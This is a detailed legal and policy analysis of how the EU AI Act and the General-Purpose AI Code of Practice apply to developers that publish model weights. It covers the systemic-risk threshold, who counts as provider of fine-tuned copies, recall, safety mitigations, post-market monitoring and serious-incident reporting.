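# Whether developers that publish model weights can meet the safety commitments of the EU general-purpose AI Code

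## Open-weight models and the EU rules that apply to them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during a model's training. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Meta, the French company Mistral and several Chinese firms have published weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models' weights on servers that they or their partners control.

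The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and extra duties on those that offer the most capable ones. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how companies can fulfil these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") asks developers of the most capable models to mitigate severe risks, to keep gathering information about a model once it is on the market, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers can do much of this from their server logs if they host the model themselves, but often cannot if they have published the weights. The Act makes no exception for developers that publish weights.

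### What publishing the weights gives away

To use a hosted model, a person sends a request to servers run by the developer or a partner, which return an answer, and the weights stay on those servers. With an open-weight model, a person can download the weights, usually from a public repository such as Hugging Face, and run the model on their own hardware without an account. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their choice. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can teach the model a new language, but it can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Users can share the original model or a changed copy (a derivative), often under a new name.

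A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up three powers. It can no longer see how people use the model, because it does not receive prompts entered into copies on other people's machines. It cannot update every copy, because people who hold the old version do not have to switch to a corrected one. It also cannot recall the model. Deleting the files from the repository stops new downloads from that page, but existing copies still work.

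Developers that publish model weights rarely lose all oversight and control of how the model is used. Many also sell access to the same model through their own servers, where they can see and control as much as any other host. Other people use the model through an independent company that runs it for them, and that company can monitor the traffic but the developer can't.

"Open-weight" is a wider term than "open-source". Under the AI Act, a model is open-source only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it and the developer publishes information on its architecture and use. A model with downloadable weights and a licence that forbids commercial use is open-weight but not open-source. A model can be open-weight, or open-source under the Act, even if the developer has not published the training data.

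### The systemic-risk class and its four duties

The heaviest duties apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP).

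The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to count training computation. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer has to count the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate private synthetic data. If it makes its model by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, it does not have to count the computation used to train the larger model. A compact open-weight model can therefore inherit a good deal from a parent above the threshold while staying below the threshold itself, though the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

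A developer whose model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, or who can foresee that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue in the notification that the model should be exempt because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the systemic-risk class, although they count towards meeting the duties that apply to models in it. Any other rule would be hard to defend for published weights, since the people who download them can try to remove the safeguards.

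Some open-weight models fall in this class. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists Mistral Large 2, whose weights Mistral published in 2024, alongside GPT-4o and Grok 4 as a model that meets the threshold.

Under Article 55(1), as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises it, providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. Publishing the weights affects some of these duties much more than others. A developer can evaluate a model on its own machines before release, whether or not it later publishes the weights. Cybersecurity is largely about preventing theft of the weights, which matters a great deal before release and much less afterwards.

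Mitigation and incident reporting are harder. The European Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risk continuously throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts with the main training run and extends through the model's use. People can use a downloaded model indefinitely. The duty to report incidents covers any incident or malfunction of the model that leads, directly or indirectly, to events such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition is not limited to incidents on the developer's own servers.

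### The open-source exemption and recital 112

The Act exempts open-source developers from three obligations, provided their models are not classed as posing systemic risk. Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), they do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or documentation for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions exist because a developer that has published the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. Publishing these reveals little about the training data, so the copyright and training-data obligations remain.

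That rationale has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous, and the legislators did not stretch it that far. In the text of the European Commission's *Recital 104*, the openness of a model with systemic risk "should not be considered to be a sufficient reason" for its provider to escape the Act's obligations. (Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation; they create no duties of their own.)

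Even among smaller models, the exemption covers fewer than are commonly called "open". The European Commission interprets it as excluding models whose licences restrict use to research, ban redistribution, or require a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. A developer can keep open-source status and still verify who downloads the model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate.

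The legislators came closest to acknowledging the difficulty that published weights create in Recital 112. The text on ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 112*, says that notifying the Commission early is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open-source, because the measures needed for compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release. The legislators asked for early notice but did not lighten the duty to comply. The recital therefore offers little help to a developer that finds it cannot monitor a model it has published, and it suggests that the time to deal with the problem was before publication.

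### Who answers for a changed copy

The duties fall on the "provider", the party that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market if the developer does so in the course of a commercial activity. The developer is then the provider, not the company that runs the repository.

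Fine-tuning complicates this because someone other than the original developer may have made the version that causes harm. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier, someone who changes another party's model, as the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a difference is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A modifier that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A modifier that exceeds the applicable limit on a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

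A third of the original training compute is a very high threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier would usually have to train on about a third as much data as the original developer did. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), the modifier would need about 5 trillion. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently qualify and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

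The principle and the indicator can conflict, for example when someone fine-tunes a powerful model for a few hours to stop it refusing requests. That person uses very little compute but may change the model's systemic risk considerably, so they could be a provider under the principle but are not one under the indicator. The Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative and promises case-by-case assessment, so it could decide otherwise. Until it does, most people who alter an open-weight model take on none of the provider's duties. The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how changes on that scale will alter the risk. This implies that it may expect the original provider to have foreseen the effects of smaller changes.

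A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by keeping its model off the EU market. If it first supplies the model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the original developer is normally still the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, the company that brought the product to the EU becomes the provider of the model. The exclusion moves the provider's duties to a company that did not train the model and may know little about how it was trained, and it does not prevent the model files from reaching Europe.

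### What signing the Code changes

The four duties bind providers whether or not they sign the voluntary Code, but signing affects how they prove compliance. If the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed a code as adequate, the European Commission focuses on checking that providers who adhere to it keep to its terms. The Commission may also count their commitments under the code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Adherence does not give providers immunity, and only compliance with harmonised European standards, which are meant to replace the Code in time, creates a legal presumption of conformity with the Act.

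Of the two best-known Western publishers of weights, Mistral signed the Code and Meta declined. Meta has the same duties for any model in the systemic-risk class, but it must show by other adequate means that it fulfils them. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains how its measures satisfy the law. A company that did not sign can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Because the Code remains the reference point even for non-signatories, a measure that is impractical for open-weight models is a problem for Meta as well as Mistral, although Meta has more freedom to propose a substitute.

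### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to mitigate risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine. The recall power is designed for developers that control their product. Withdrawing a hosted model would end its use, but an order to withdraw published weights could close only the developer's download page and its own hosted service, and copies already downloaded would remain.

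Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission reads this as also covering later versions that the same developer builds on the same main training run. Many existing open-weight models fall under this transition, including Meta's Llama models up to Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. EU legislators postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but the delays listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category.

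The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

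A publisher of weights would find the question about monitoring the hardest to answer, but no open-weight developer is publicly known to have received it. Virkkunen named no companies, and Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked them. The Asian recipients may well include Chinese developers that publish their weights. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people to monitor companies including DeepSeek, one of the best known of these developers, but that does not show that DeepSeek received a formal request. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had skipped some providers with which it was already in close contact, so a lack of public information about a particular company is weak evidence of whether it received a request.

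The Commission has since named two companies that it questioned, OpenAI and Anthropic, both known mainly for hosted models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked them in November 2026 for more detail about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

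## The Code's text on safety mitigations and the decision to release

Two commitments in the Code largely determine whether a developer may release a model. Under Commitment 4, a Signatory (a developer that has signed the Code) decides whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. Under Commitment 5, it adopts safety mitigations, such as data filtering or refusal training, to make them acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has no separate version of either commitment for open-weight models, so the same text applies even to developers that cannot switch their models off.

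### Deciding whether the risks are acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, a Signatory's Framework (its written policy on severe risks) must explain how the Signatory will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Signatory must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each tier describes a measurable level of capability, and the Signatory may add other measures, such as a risk estimate. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

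The Code lets providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, as CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observes. CSET argues that they cannot adjust this level to suit a particular release because they must define it beforehand. However, the Code allows a Signatory to revise its Framework, including the risk tiers, if it records what changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A provider could therefore change the level to suit a release, even shortly beforehand, although the AI Office would see the change.

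The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, evaluations that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and mitigations that someone may circumvent, deactivate or subvert. This margin needs to be larger for published weights. If a hosted model's refusal training starts to fail, its developer can add a filter or suspend the service. A developer can't do either for copies of weights it has published, so the margin has to hold for as long as people use them, including against fine-tuning methods not yet invented.

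Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must first take measures to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable". A developer that hosts its model can meet this requirement by managing the risks as they change, but one that publishes the weights must rely much more on a forecast made before release.

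### What recall can mean for downloaded weights

If the risks are not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the Signatory to add mitigations, assess the risks again and, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and take no further action.

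Neither the Code's glossary nor the Act's list of definitions explains what recalling a *model* means. The Act's list, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, applies recall and withdrawal only to AI systems, the products that developers build around models. Recalling a system means "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal means any measure aiming to stop a system already in the supply chain from reaching the market.

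Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. By analogy, a developer could recall published weights by making a serious attempt: deleting the files, asking repositories to take down mirrors and derivatives, and asking companies that host the model to stop. Some repositories and companies might cooperate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can adopt terms of service under which they remove models modified for harmful purposes. None of these steps would delete copies that people have saved on private disks.

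Changing the licence, which Measure 4.2 gives as a way to restrict availability, would probably achieve less. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, so people who already hold the model keep their rights. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

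Such a recall might fit the Act's definition and still leave the risk almost unchanged. Measure 4.2 calls for measures that *ensure* acceptable risk, and an attempted recall that leaves working copies in circulation does not clearly meet that standard. A developer that plans to publish should therefore set its safety margin as if it could not recall the model.

### Two readings of Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations. They must be robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer of open-weight models could read that last phrase as a concession or as an extra demand.

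On the lenient reading, they are a concession, because a developer cannot run a filter on someone else's computer and a rule that takes distribution into account should not require it to. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In the plan that opens the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that commitments "may need to be adapted" to the different tools providers have when they release weights freely.

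On the strict reading, the words raise the standard, because how a developer distributes a model determines what attackers can do to it. If a hosted service offers no fine-tuning, its developer has little reason to fear fine-tuning attacks unless someone steals the weights. Anyone can fine-tune published weights, so mitigations that are robust enough for the hosted service may be far too weak for a model whose weights are published. The phrase probably comes from the Act, whose Recital 110 lists "release and distribution strategies" directly before "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. An appendix to the Code also treats both as sources of risk.

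The Code's rule of interpretation and its glossary both favour the strict reading. Under recital (i), Signatories accept that they must interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for that purpose, with no reference to what a provider finds feasible. It also defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Under Measure 5.1, mitigations must be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust", so robustness is part of the minimum.

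The third draft's remark does not outweigh this. It concerns the tools a provider can use, and a provider with fewer tools may still have to reduce the risk to the same level. The remark also has no counterpart in the final recital on proportionality, which states only that mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. That omission is weak evidence, though, because the remark came from a drafting plan and was never a commitment. The change in the measure itself is stronger evidence. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) encouraged Signatories to consider six kinds of mitigation and, in that measure, mentioned neither robustness nor the release strategy. The final measure requires robustness and refers to the release strategy.

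Even on the strict reading, how robust safeguards must be depends on the model's risk. If a model would pose an acceptable risk with every safeguard removed, its developer can publish it with weak safeguards. The strict reading therefore does not automatically ban publishing the most capable models, although safeguards in published weights are hard to protect. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs also say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

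The lenient reading is still right that Signatories can choose their mitigations, because Measure 5.1 lists them only as examples. A developer of open-weight models does not need an output filter, but it must reach an acceptable level of risk without one. If it can't, Measure 4.2 bars the release. The AI Office could still interpret these requirements less strictly, because recital (i) also ties the Code's interpretation to the Office's guidance.

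### Which mitigations still work after publication

Most of the eight examples in Measure 5.1 lose some or all of their force once the weights are public.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | Effect once the weights are public |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Continues, because the model never learned the removed material, although an attacker can try to teach it |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Continues only where whoever runs the model also runs the filter |
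| Changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse | Continues in unmodified copies, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Staging access to the model | Ends |
| Offering tools that other actors can use | Depends on whether they use them |
| High-assurance quantitative guarantees about behaviour | May lapse when someone changes the weights |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as model identification | Depends on the people who run the agents and on those who deal with them |
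| Other emerging mitigations | Varies |

Data filtering is the only established technique on the list that needs no one's cooperation after release and still works after a little fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is up to ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, but may also reduce useful capabilities. Because the Code defines risk tiers by capability, filtering might even keep a model below a tier that it would otherwise reach. Refusal training cannot do that, because it leaves the capability in the model.

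Several of the other measures protect against careless users much better than against determined attackers. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, and a company that hosts the model for customers can install it, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack will leave it out. A person running their own copy can also strip out an AI agent's identification, but websites and other agents could then refuse to deal with it.

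The Code's examples of safety mitigations do not include tamper resistance, which is a safeguard's ability to survive when someone who holds the weights deliberately tries to remove it. The requirement itself refers to fine-tuning attacks, but techniques designed to resist them would have to count as "other emerging safety mitigations".

Measure 5.1 does, however, include delaying publication. Its ways to stage access include not making the weights available for download "initially" and expanding access gradually on the basis of post-market monitoring. The comparable item in the second draft mentioned restricting access to vetted users but did not mention withholding the weights. A developer could host the model for some months, study how people use it, fix the problems it finds and only then decide whether to publish the weights. However, a hosted trial reveals little about fine-tuning attacks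 unless the service lets users fine-tune the model.

A developer that hosts a model first and publishes its weights later probably has to repeat its risk assessment before publishing them. Measure 7.6 requires a Signatory to update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies a release to the AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Publishing the weights would undermine a justification that relied on output filters. When a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the developer must finish both the update and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. Exempting publication on the argument that it changes only the distribution, not the model, would defeat the purpose of this rule, because an assessment completed after publication could no longer affect the decision to publish.

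### Why the burden falls on tests before release

Recital 114 of the Act, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, calls for evaluating a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". This applies to hosted models as well as those with published weights. Two appendices to the Code make the tests considerably more demanding for a developer that intends to publish weights.

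Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to be at least as good at elicitation, or drawing out everything a model can do, as the misuse actors in the developer's own risk scenarios. For a hosted model, such an actor might be limited to writing prompts. With published weights, the same actor can fine-tune the model on specialist data, connect it to any tool and run it for as long as they can pay for the computing time, so evaluators have to do the same. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but people who download the weights have no time limit.

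Under Appendix 3.3, the more a Signatory's finding of acceptable risk depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the Signatory must test it, including against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. The Signatory must also consider how likely the mitigation is to become less effective.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about making pathogens. To justify publishing the weights, it can argue that the refusals will withstand attack, in which case Appendix 3.3 requires extensive attempts to break them. Or it can argue that the model would not be dangerous even without the refusals, in which case Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to remove them and measure what the model can do. The developer can collect the evidence for either argument on its own machines, so open-weight developers can meet these duties. As models become more capable, it becomes harder to argue that they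 are harmless without safeguards, and developers must then rely more on the safeguards.

Measures 7.2 and 7.3 require the Model Report to include a detailed justification of the release, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, the limitations of each safety mitigation, and a comparison of the risks with mitigations in place and with the model fully elicited. A developer that knows people can remove its model's refusal training must therefore tell the AI Office and explain why it published the weights anyway.

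The developer must also keep the report current after publication. Under Measure 7.6, changes that may require an update include further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. The measure does not limit these to changes the developer made. In the glossary, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including those with few or no safeguards. It is unclear whether this includes derivatives made by third parties. If it doesn't, many derivatives would not be assessed at all, because most downstream modifiers use too little compute to become providers themselves. A developer can update the report either way, but if it finds an unacceptable risk, the remedies in Measure 4.2 will do little about copies already in circulation.

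### Provisions that make open release easier

Under Recital (f), methods that providers can show achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means deserve recognition as advancing the state of the art and consideration for wider adoption. A developer of open-weight models could cite this recital, and the glossary, which allows "appropriate" measures to be innovative, to defend heavy data filtering as a substitute for output filters. But it would have to demonstrate that the outcome is at least as good, so the recital doesn't excuse a developer that merely lacks the means to monitor or filter.

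The Code's relief from security duties is more concrete. Under Commitment 6, a Signatory must protect a model against theft and unauthorised access only until it publishes or securely deletes the weights. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is available for free. This exemption also helps developers of weaker hosted models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a similar exemption in its template for a Framework based on the Code.

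Publishing a model's weights ends the security duty for that model, but Commitments 4 and 5 still apply. If a Signatory concludes in its risk assessment that theft of the weights would create an unacceptable risk, it can hardly find that publishing them is acceptable. It would need to show that something had changed since the assessment, for example that comparable models had become widely available or that it had removed the dangerous capability.

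Appendix 2 provides a third form of relief, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different risk scenario. It must have no known differences, such as in its affordances or safeguards, that would foreseeably increase the risk. A Signatory that meets these conditions for a risk can skip independent external evaluation of that risk. If it meets them for every systemic risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models.

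A reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk process, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Signatory must also have "sufficient visibility" into the model. The Code assumes that Signatories have this visibility into their own models, and into another company's model if they have all the information they would need to carry out the full risk process themselves, "including the model parameters". A rival's published weights provide only part of that information, because they do not show what training data the rival used or how it built its safeguards. Without the rest, the Signatory would have to show in some other way that it knows enough about the model, and allow a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know.

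The route works best for a developer that compares a new open-weight model with its own older one. Mistral Large 2 meets the date condition because it came out in 2024, and Mistral has full visibility into it. It could serve as a reference for later Mistral models that are no more capable, provided nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. A hosted model is a much poorer reference for an open-weight one, even with identical capabilities, because users can remove the open-weight model's safeguards. Appendix 2 is also narrower than an argument from marginal risk (the risk that a release adds to what existing models already make possible), because it requires that the similar model already available also qualify as safe.

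### Safeguards in addition to monitoring

Özcan and colleagues say the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models and "instead encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards", as well as on documenting their models clearly and warning the people who build on them. They are right that much of the work comes before release. Measure 4.2 makes release conditional on acceptable risk, and the strict reading of Measure 5.1, together with the testing rules, requires more evidence from a developer before it gives up control of the weights.

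However, the word "instead" is wrong, because the Code's final text contains no clause that lets a developer replace monitoring with stronger safeguards. Measure 3.5 requires every Signatory to conduct appropriate post-market monitoring, and Commitment 9 requires them all to track and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter also doesn't contain the acknowledgement that Özcan and colleagues describe. The closest official statement is recital 112 of the Act, which says that compliance may be harder after an open-source release.

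The second draft did distinguish between open-source providers and those offering closed models through their own servers. It suggested monitoring methods such as reporting channels and searches of public forums to all Signatories, expressly including open-source providers, and encouraged closed-model providers to analyse usage logs as well. It still committed both groups to post-release monitoring at the highest risk tier.

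## The Code's text on monitoring and serious incidents after release

Neither Measure 3.5, on monitoring, nor Commitment 9, on serious incidents, requires a developer to log what users type, so a developer that publishes its weights can comply with much of both. However, its incident reports will often lack detail, because the best evidence of what a model contributed to an incident is in the prompts and outputs, which the developer does not see.

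### What Measure 3.5 requires

The text by Samwald and colleagues requires a Signatory to conduct "appropriate" monitoring to learn whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. The Signatory must also use its best efforts to gather information for its Framework's forecasts of when its models will pass the next risk tier.

Signatories must "take into account" the measure's eleven examples of monitoring methods, but they can reject a method as unsuitable for their model and still comply. They probably could not reject all eleven without using other methods instead, because their monitoring must still be suitable for assessing the risk. Measure 10.1 also requires Signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so a developer that decides against a method should have its reasons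 on file.

The table sorts the methods by whether a developer can use them for copies that other people have downloaded.

| Method in Measure 3.5 | Use for downloaded copies | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting channels, including anonymous ones | Fully | Anyone can write to the developer, wherever they run the model |
| Incident reporting forms | Fully | The developer can link to a form from the download page |
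| Bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) | Fully | Researchers can test their own copies |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Fully | Anyone can run the tests |
| Frequent dialogues with affected groups | Fully | These need no access to the model |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Fully | The developer needs no access to the users' machines |
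| Supporting scientific study of the model | Fully | Researchers can examine the weights directly |
| Collecting feedback from end users | Partly | People who use another company's product may not know which model it runs on |
| Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions | Partly | The developer learns only of breaches that someone reports or makes public |
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | Not at all | Prompts and answers stay on other people's machines |
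| Monitoring what third parties cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Not at all | Anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning |

An open-weight developer loses nothing by skipping the last method, because its only example is the hidden reasoning of models whose weights are not public. Outsiders cannot check that reasoning.

Losing the logs matters far more, because logging is the only method that routinely collects evidence from people who don't want to be noticed. Seven of the eleven methods work without hosting, but they mostly depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it, or on the results becoming public. Someone who plans an attack with a private copy may leave nothing for the developer to find until the attack happens, and perhaps not even then. The Code mentions watermarks (hidden patterns that software can detect in a model's output) as an aid to logging.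 If a watermark survived in published weights, the developer might recognise an output that someone else had found, but it still wouldn't see the prompt.

An open-weight developer can make up for part of this loss with logs from companies that run the model for their own customers. Recital (e) of the Code encourages Signatories to make agreements with licensees and downstream companies to share information about risks. A company can refuse such an agreement if the licence already lets it use the model without one.

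Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", including another developer's, can also be a reason to update the Model Report. The glossary defines similarity by capabilities, tendencies and affordances, based on the information the Signatory has. If the developer of a comparable hosted model publishes an account of how criminals misused it, an open-weight developer should treat that account as evidence about its own model. The evidence is indirect, but it may come from logs that the open-weight developer could not have collected.

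### Monitoring the developer's own products

Measure 3.5 leaves a Signatory less choice if it provides or deploys AI systems that contain its own model, because it must then monitor the model as part of those systems. A developer that publishes weights and also runs a chat assistant on the same model therefore can't argue that monitoring is impossible for open-weight models in general.

The wording refers to AI systems rather than models, so it may not cover a bare programming interface that lets customers send requests to the model. Logging that interface would then be only one of the eleven methods to take into account. But a developer that already receives the traffic would struggle to explain how monitoring that excludes it is appropriate.

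Traffic from the developer's own service is a skewed sample of how people use an open-weight model. It can reveal new jailbreaks, common mistakes and unexpected uses, many of which will carry over to downloaded copies. It reveals much less about deliberate misuse, because a person who expects a hosted service to block or report them can download the weights instead. It reveals nothing about derivatives that the developer doesn't host. A low rate of misuse on the developer's service is therefore poor evidence that misuse is rare elsewhere.

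### Access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires Signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to the model after release. The access must cover the most capable versions on the market, their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and the corresponding versions with the fewest safety mitigations. A Signatory is exempt from this requirement for any risk on which the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

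The measure lists publishing the weights as one way to give access, alongside a programming interface, visits to the developer's premises and developer-supplied hardware. Evaluators who download a model can run it as often as they like, read its reasoning and inspect its internals, which few hosted services allow. The words "as appropriate" leave it unclear whether publishing the weights is enough for the largest models, which need expensive servers. An evaluator who can download the files but can't afford to run them arguably lacks adequate free access. The developer could solve this by also offering free use of a hosted copy.

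Publishing the released version does not give access to an unpublished version with fewer safeguards. Developers sometimes train a "helpful-only" version to follow instructions without refusing dangerous ones, and use it to measure what the model can do. A developer that tested its model properly before release probably has such a version. Appendix 3.4, as reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), requires evaluation teams to have suitable access at that stage to the versions with the fewest mitigations. A developer that keeps a helpful-only version to itself must also give outside evaluators access to it after release. It doesn't have to publish this version, and it may choose fewer evaluators and impose stricter security for it.

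The Code puts the duty on the Signatory, even though evaluators can make their own version by fine-tuning the refusals out of the public weights. A version that evaluators make on a small budget may also be less capable than the developer's own. Publishing a base model, the version before any training to follow instructions, may not be enough either. It may have no refusal training, but it also lacks the later training that made the released version more useful. If the released version is the one with the fewest safeguards, the public download is enough.

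Signatories must also publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and must not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing the results. The protection has conditions, including that evaluators must not use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A developer cannot cut off an evaluator who has already downloaded the weights, so for open-weight models the promise mainly protects evaluators from lawsuits. A licence might forbid using the model to write malware, which an evaluator may have to do to test it.

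### Finding and reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 gives a Signatory three duties for finding serious incidents, none of which requires it to host the model. The Signatory must consider the methods in Measure 3.5 and review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also make it easier for other people to report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the Signatory or the authorities.

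Signatories must facilitate reports from downstream modifiers, among others. This suggests that the commitment covers incidents involving modified copies, at least when the original model contributed to the harm. The wording of the deadlines supports this reading, because they apply when the involvement of the Signatory's model led to the harm "directly or indirectly". A developer could reply that a copy modified by someone else is no longer its model, and the glossary does not settle the point. Recital (j) makes it less risky to report doubtful cases, because it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

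Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for an initial report, "save in exceptional circumstances", according to the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

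All four deadlines run from the day the Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, however long ago the incident happened. A developer that sees little of how people use its model will therefore face fewer deadlines. The duty to search for incidents limits this advantage. An open-weight developer does not miss a deadline by failing to report an incident it could not reasonably have found, but it breaches Measure 9.1 if it never looked. An absence of reports from such a developer is weak evidence that its model has caused no harm.

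Measure 9.2 lists nine items that Signatories must report "to the best of their knowledge". The first seven belong in the initial report, and the last two, a root-cause analysis and related patterns from monitoring, can follow. A Signatory that does not yet have some of the information must record in its report what is missing. While the incident remains unresolved, the Signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years.

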